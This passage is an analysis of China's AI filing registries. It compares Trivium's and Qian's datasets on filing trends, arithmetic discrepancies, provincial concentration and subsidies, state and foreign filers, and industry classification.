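Trivium's estimate fits the middle of 2024 well but is too high for the seven months before Trivium published it. Trivium would have to have missed about 270 deep synthesis records for the true rate in those months to reach even 250. So the growth of early 2024 did not last through the winter. The eighth to tenth batches were shorter on average than the sixth and seventh, even though the CAC left more time between them.

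The pace then recovered, if Qian's total is roughly complete, possibly in part because of DeepSeek. In the generative AI data, Qian found that services using existing models surged about three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and new models surged about six months after the release. Qian links these surges to reports of companies rushing to use DeepSeek and developers rushing to compete with it.

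The official totals show a similar pattern, though a weak one for applications. Local registrations rose from about 18 a month in the first quarter of 2025 to 25 in the second, then fell back to 18. The second-quarter increase amounts to only about 20 applications. Filings rose more, from 15 a month to 31 and then to 43 between July and October. The deep synthesis rate also rose at about the right time, but because it is estimated from a rounded total, it can't show what caused the rise.

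### Sums that don't add up

Trivium reports 75 filings for China's three state telecom companies, but its figures for each company (41 for China Mobile, 38 for China Telecom and 6 for China Unicom) add up to 85. A single wrong digit could explain the difference, since the correct figure could be 31 for China Mobile, 28 for China Telecom or 85 for the total. Ten records make little difference among 3,739, but anyone citing the telecom figures should recount them in the spreadsheet.

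Trivium's table of provinces has a smaller gap. It adds up to 3,726, or 13 fewer than the full count. Some of the missing records may belong to central state-owned enterprises. On the generative AI list, the filing number for the oil company PetroChina's Kunlun model starts with "ZhongYangQiYe" ("central enterprise") where other numbers have a province.

### Five provinces, and what their cities pay

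Both datasets show filers concentrated in the same five places. In Trivium's count, Beijing has 1,060 records, Guangdong 735, Shanghai 616, Zhejiang 381 and Jiangsu 186. Together they make up almost 80% of the total. According to Qian, the five account for over 80% of model development and deployment.

These figures show where the filing company is registered, which may not be where its engineers work. One of Amazon's two filing numbers starts with an area code in Ningxia, a north-western region with only seven records, so Ningxia's count probably includes an American cloud company.

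Local governments also pay companies to file, so Qian warns against treating the counts as a measure of innovation. Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025. Dozens of cities in the five provinces offer one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan per filing, and some local governments add vouchers for computing power. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for foundation models trained on more than 10 billion tokens (pieces of text). That is very little training data for a modern language model.

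These are large sums for a small developer. MiniMax, a Chinese AI startup, reported spending about $535,000 on rented computing to train its M1 model, which is less than Xuhui's reward for a filing. A company could reasonably choose its address to get that money, or file a product it would otherwise have kept to itself.

It is harder to say how much of the concentration the subsidies cause. The five provinces are rich and have many engineers, so they would lead without any rewards, and their wealth also lets them pay the most. The larger rewards seem to be for AI models, so they would affect the generative AI list more directly. Haizhu district's reward for an algorithm filing is at most 200,000 yuan.

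Deep synthesis filing numbers appear to start with a district code, so they could be used for a rough test of whether Xuhui's reward increased filings. IKEA's number, for example, starts with 310104, the code for Xuhui. If numbers with that code became more common after the district raised its reward, while those of similar districts did not, the reward would be a likely cause.

### State and foreign filers

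Trivium classified 834 records, about 22%, as belonging to filers with ties to the state. Its broad definition covers state-owned enterprises, state research institutes, university-owned companies, state media affiliates, and any company in which a state entity or investment fund holds shares. Some of these stakes are small. Trivium counted Huawei and ByteDance as private and noted that many people would disagree.

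Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*, a newsletter article based on Trivium's data, wrongly attributes the 22% to state-owned enterprises alone. The figure also covers other entities, which the state does not necessarily control.

In regions with few filings, the state's share can be much higher. State-owned or state-funded enterprises account for three of Inner Mongolia's five records, and state-affiliated bodies for four of Jilin's seven. Trivium says this is because few others in these places have the money for such a project. With so few records, one or two more private filers would lower these shares considerably.

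Trivium also examined several models from central state-owned enterprises and concluded that only China Mobile's seemed to result from true in-house innovation. State media reported that PetroChina built Kunlun with help from China Mobile, Huawei and the speech technology company iFlytek. The electricity company State Grid said it would use DeepSeek to improve its own model. This evidence comes from press reports and company announcements, since the lists don't show a filer's partners. Trivium thinks more highly of state laboratories, and found at least 30 records from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates.

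Qian likewise finds that private companies have been ahead in every year since 2023 and that state bodies have mostly built specialised tools. Tongji University's civil engineering college, for example, filed a model called CivilGPT. Public hospitals had five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks had seven customer service assistants.

Few foreign companies appear on the lists. Trivium identified 13 multinationals with 19 records, or 0.5% of the total. It did not count companies from Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan as foreign, and it may have missed joint ventures. It also left out an apparent Grammarly filing because a local consulting firm may have submitted it. Even if Trivium missed half of all foreign filings, they would make up only about 1% of the total.

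Most of the 13 use generative AI to support a business they already had. IKEA's algorithm recommends products and summarises reviews, and GE Healthcare's answers questions about equipment manuals. Canva, the Australian design company, is the only one that filed as a technical supporter. Trivium attributes the low number to technical and regulatory barriers and geopolitical risk. That is plausible, but the lists contain no information about companies that did not file.

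### Sorting records by industry

Trivium had DeepSeek assign each record to a single industry category and then reviewed 500 of the assignments. Trivium says DeepSeek did fairly well but gives no error rate. If 5% of the labels were wrong, about 190 records would be in the wrong category, almost as many as the whole health category contains. The large differences between categories would remain despite such errors, but education's lead over health, 222 records to 203, might not.

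The two biggest categories are multimedia, with 1,114 records, and general-purpose AI, with 939. Trivium calls both "foundational" and concludes that Chinese companies are still competing more over basic technology than over industry applications. But the multimedia category includes face-swapping, noise reduction and voice-changing apps, which a company can build on someone else's model. The share of records that involve basic technology must therefore be lower than the 54% Trivium reports, but the labels don't show by how much.

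Gradient Flow went further and wrote that over half of the registered tools are foundation models, meaning large models that others can adapt for many tasks. Neither the lists nor Trivium's labels support that.

### Looking for the next DeepSeek

Trivium wanted to identify companies that might match DeepSeek, so it used filings by technical supporters as a sign of advanced work. It reasoned that a company with serious technology will probably sell access to it, while one that files only as a provider has probably built an app on another company's model. Counting only technical supporters reduces the 3,739 records to 1,104, from about 650 companies.

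This makes sense as a first filter, but it will let through many companies with modest technology. A firm that sells a simple voice changer through an API also counts as a technical supporter, as does one that adapts an open model and resells it.

The figure of 1,104 is also surprisingly high. The law firm Guantao's count for the first seven batches implies about 480 supporters. If all 1,104 were on the deep synthesis list, supporters would have to make up nearly half of the next three batches, up from a quarter of the first seven. More likely, Trivium also gave the business label to some generative AI records.

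Names are an even weaker guide. The phrase "large model" (大模型) appears in 971 records, but Trivium guesses that most of these are for lightly adapted copies of models such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. Qian's data can't settle this because it groups models that a company trained from scratch with ones it fine-tuned.

A large number of filings does not indicate a strong developer either. As Trivium points out, companies with many apps and subsidiaries have more to file. Alibaba and its affiliate Ant have 66 records, the games company NetEase has 37, and Canva has five, while DeepSeek and Moonshot have three each.

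### A scramble or a market?

Trivium describes an "all-out scramble" in which big technology companies build their own basic models to avoid depending on a rival's. Qian describes private companies building for particular markets, with local governments competing to attract them.

The two accounts differ partly because they classify the same products differently. For example, all four of China's biggest technology companies offer digital humans. Trivium's scheme would probably put a digital human generator under multimedia and so count it as foundational, while Qian sees it as a commercial product for livestream sales. Qian's reading seems better for these filings, since the lists describe what a product does and include almost nothing about the underlying technology.

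Trivium expected the competition to move from basic models to applications, and the official totals since then partly support this. Applications that call an existing model made up about 31% of the generative AI records in March 2025. By the end of October 2026 they made up 43%, judging by the latest totals from the Cyberspace Administration of China. More companies are building on other companies' models, but the totals don't show whether those companies serve particular industries, as Trivium predicted they would.

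Qian found that leading developers filed fewer new models in 2025 and interprets this as consolidation. But Qian acknowledges that new versions of a model rarely lead to a new filing, so the number of filings could fall even if the companies were working as hard as ever.

Qian argues more broadly that China's AI development is "a free-for-all, not a central plan". Private companies have a large lead among filers in both datasets, and the local subsidies are well documented. But the filer's identity doesn't show who funded or directed the work. In February 2025, for instance, Premier Li Qiang urged central state-owned enterprises to spend more on AI, and a private supplier could benefit from that spending without the lists showing it. The filing rules also exclude military research and companies' internal systems, where the state may play a larger part than it does in consumer apps.
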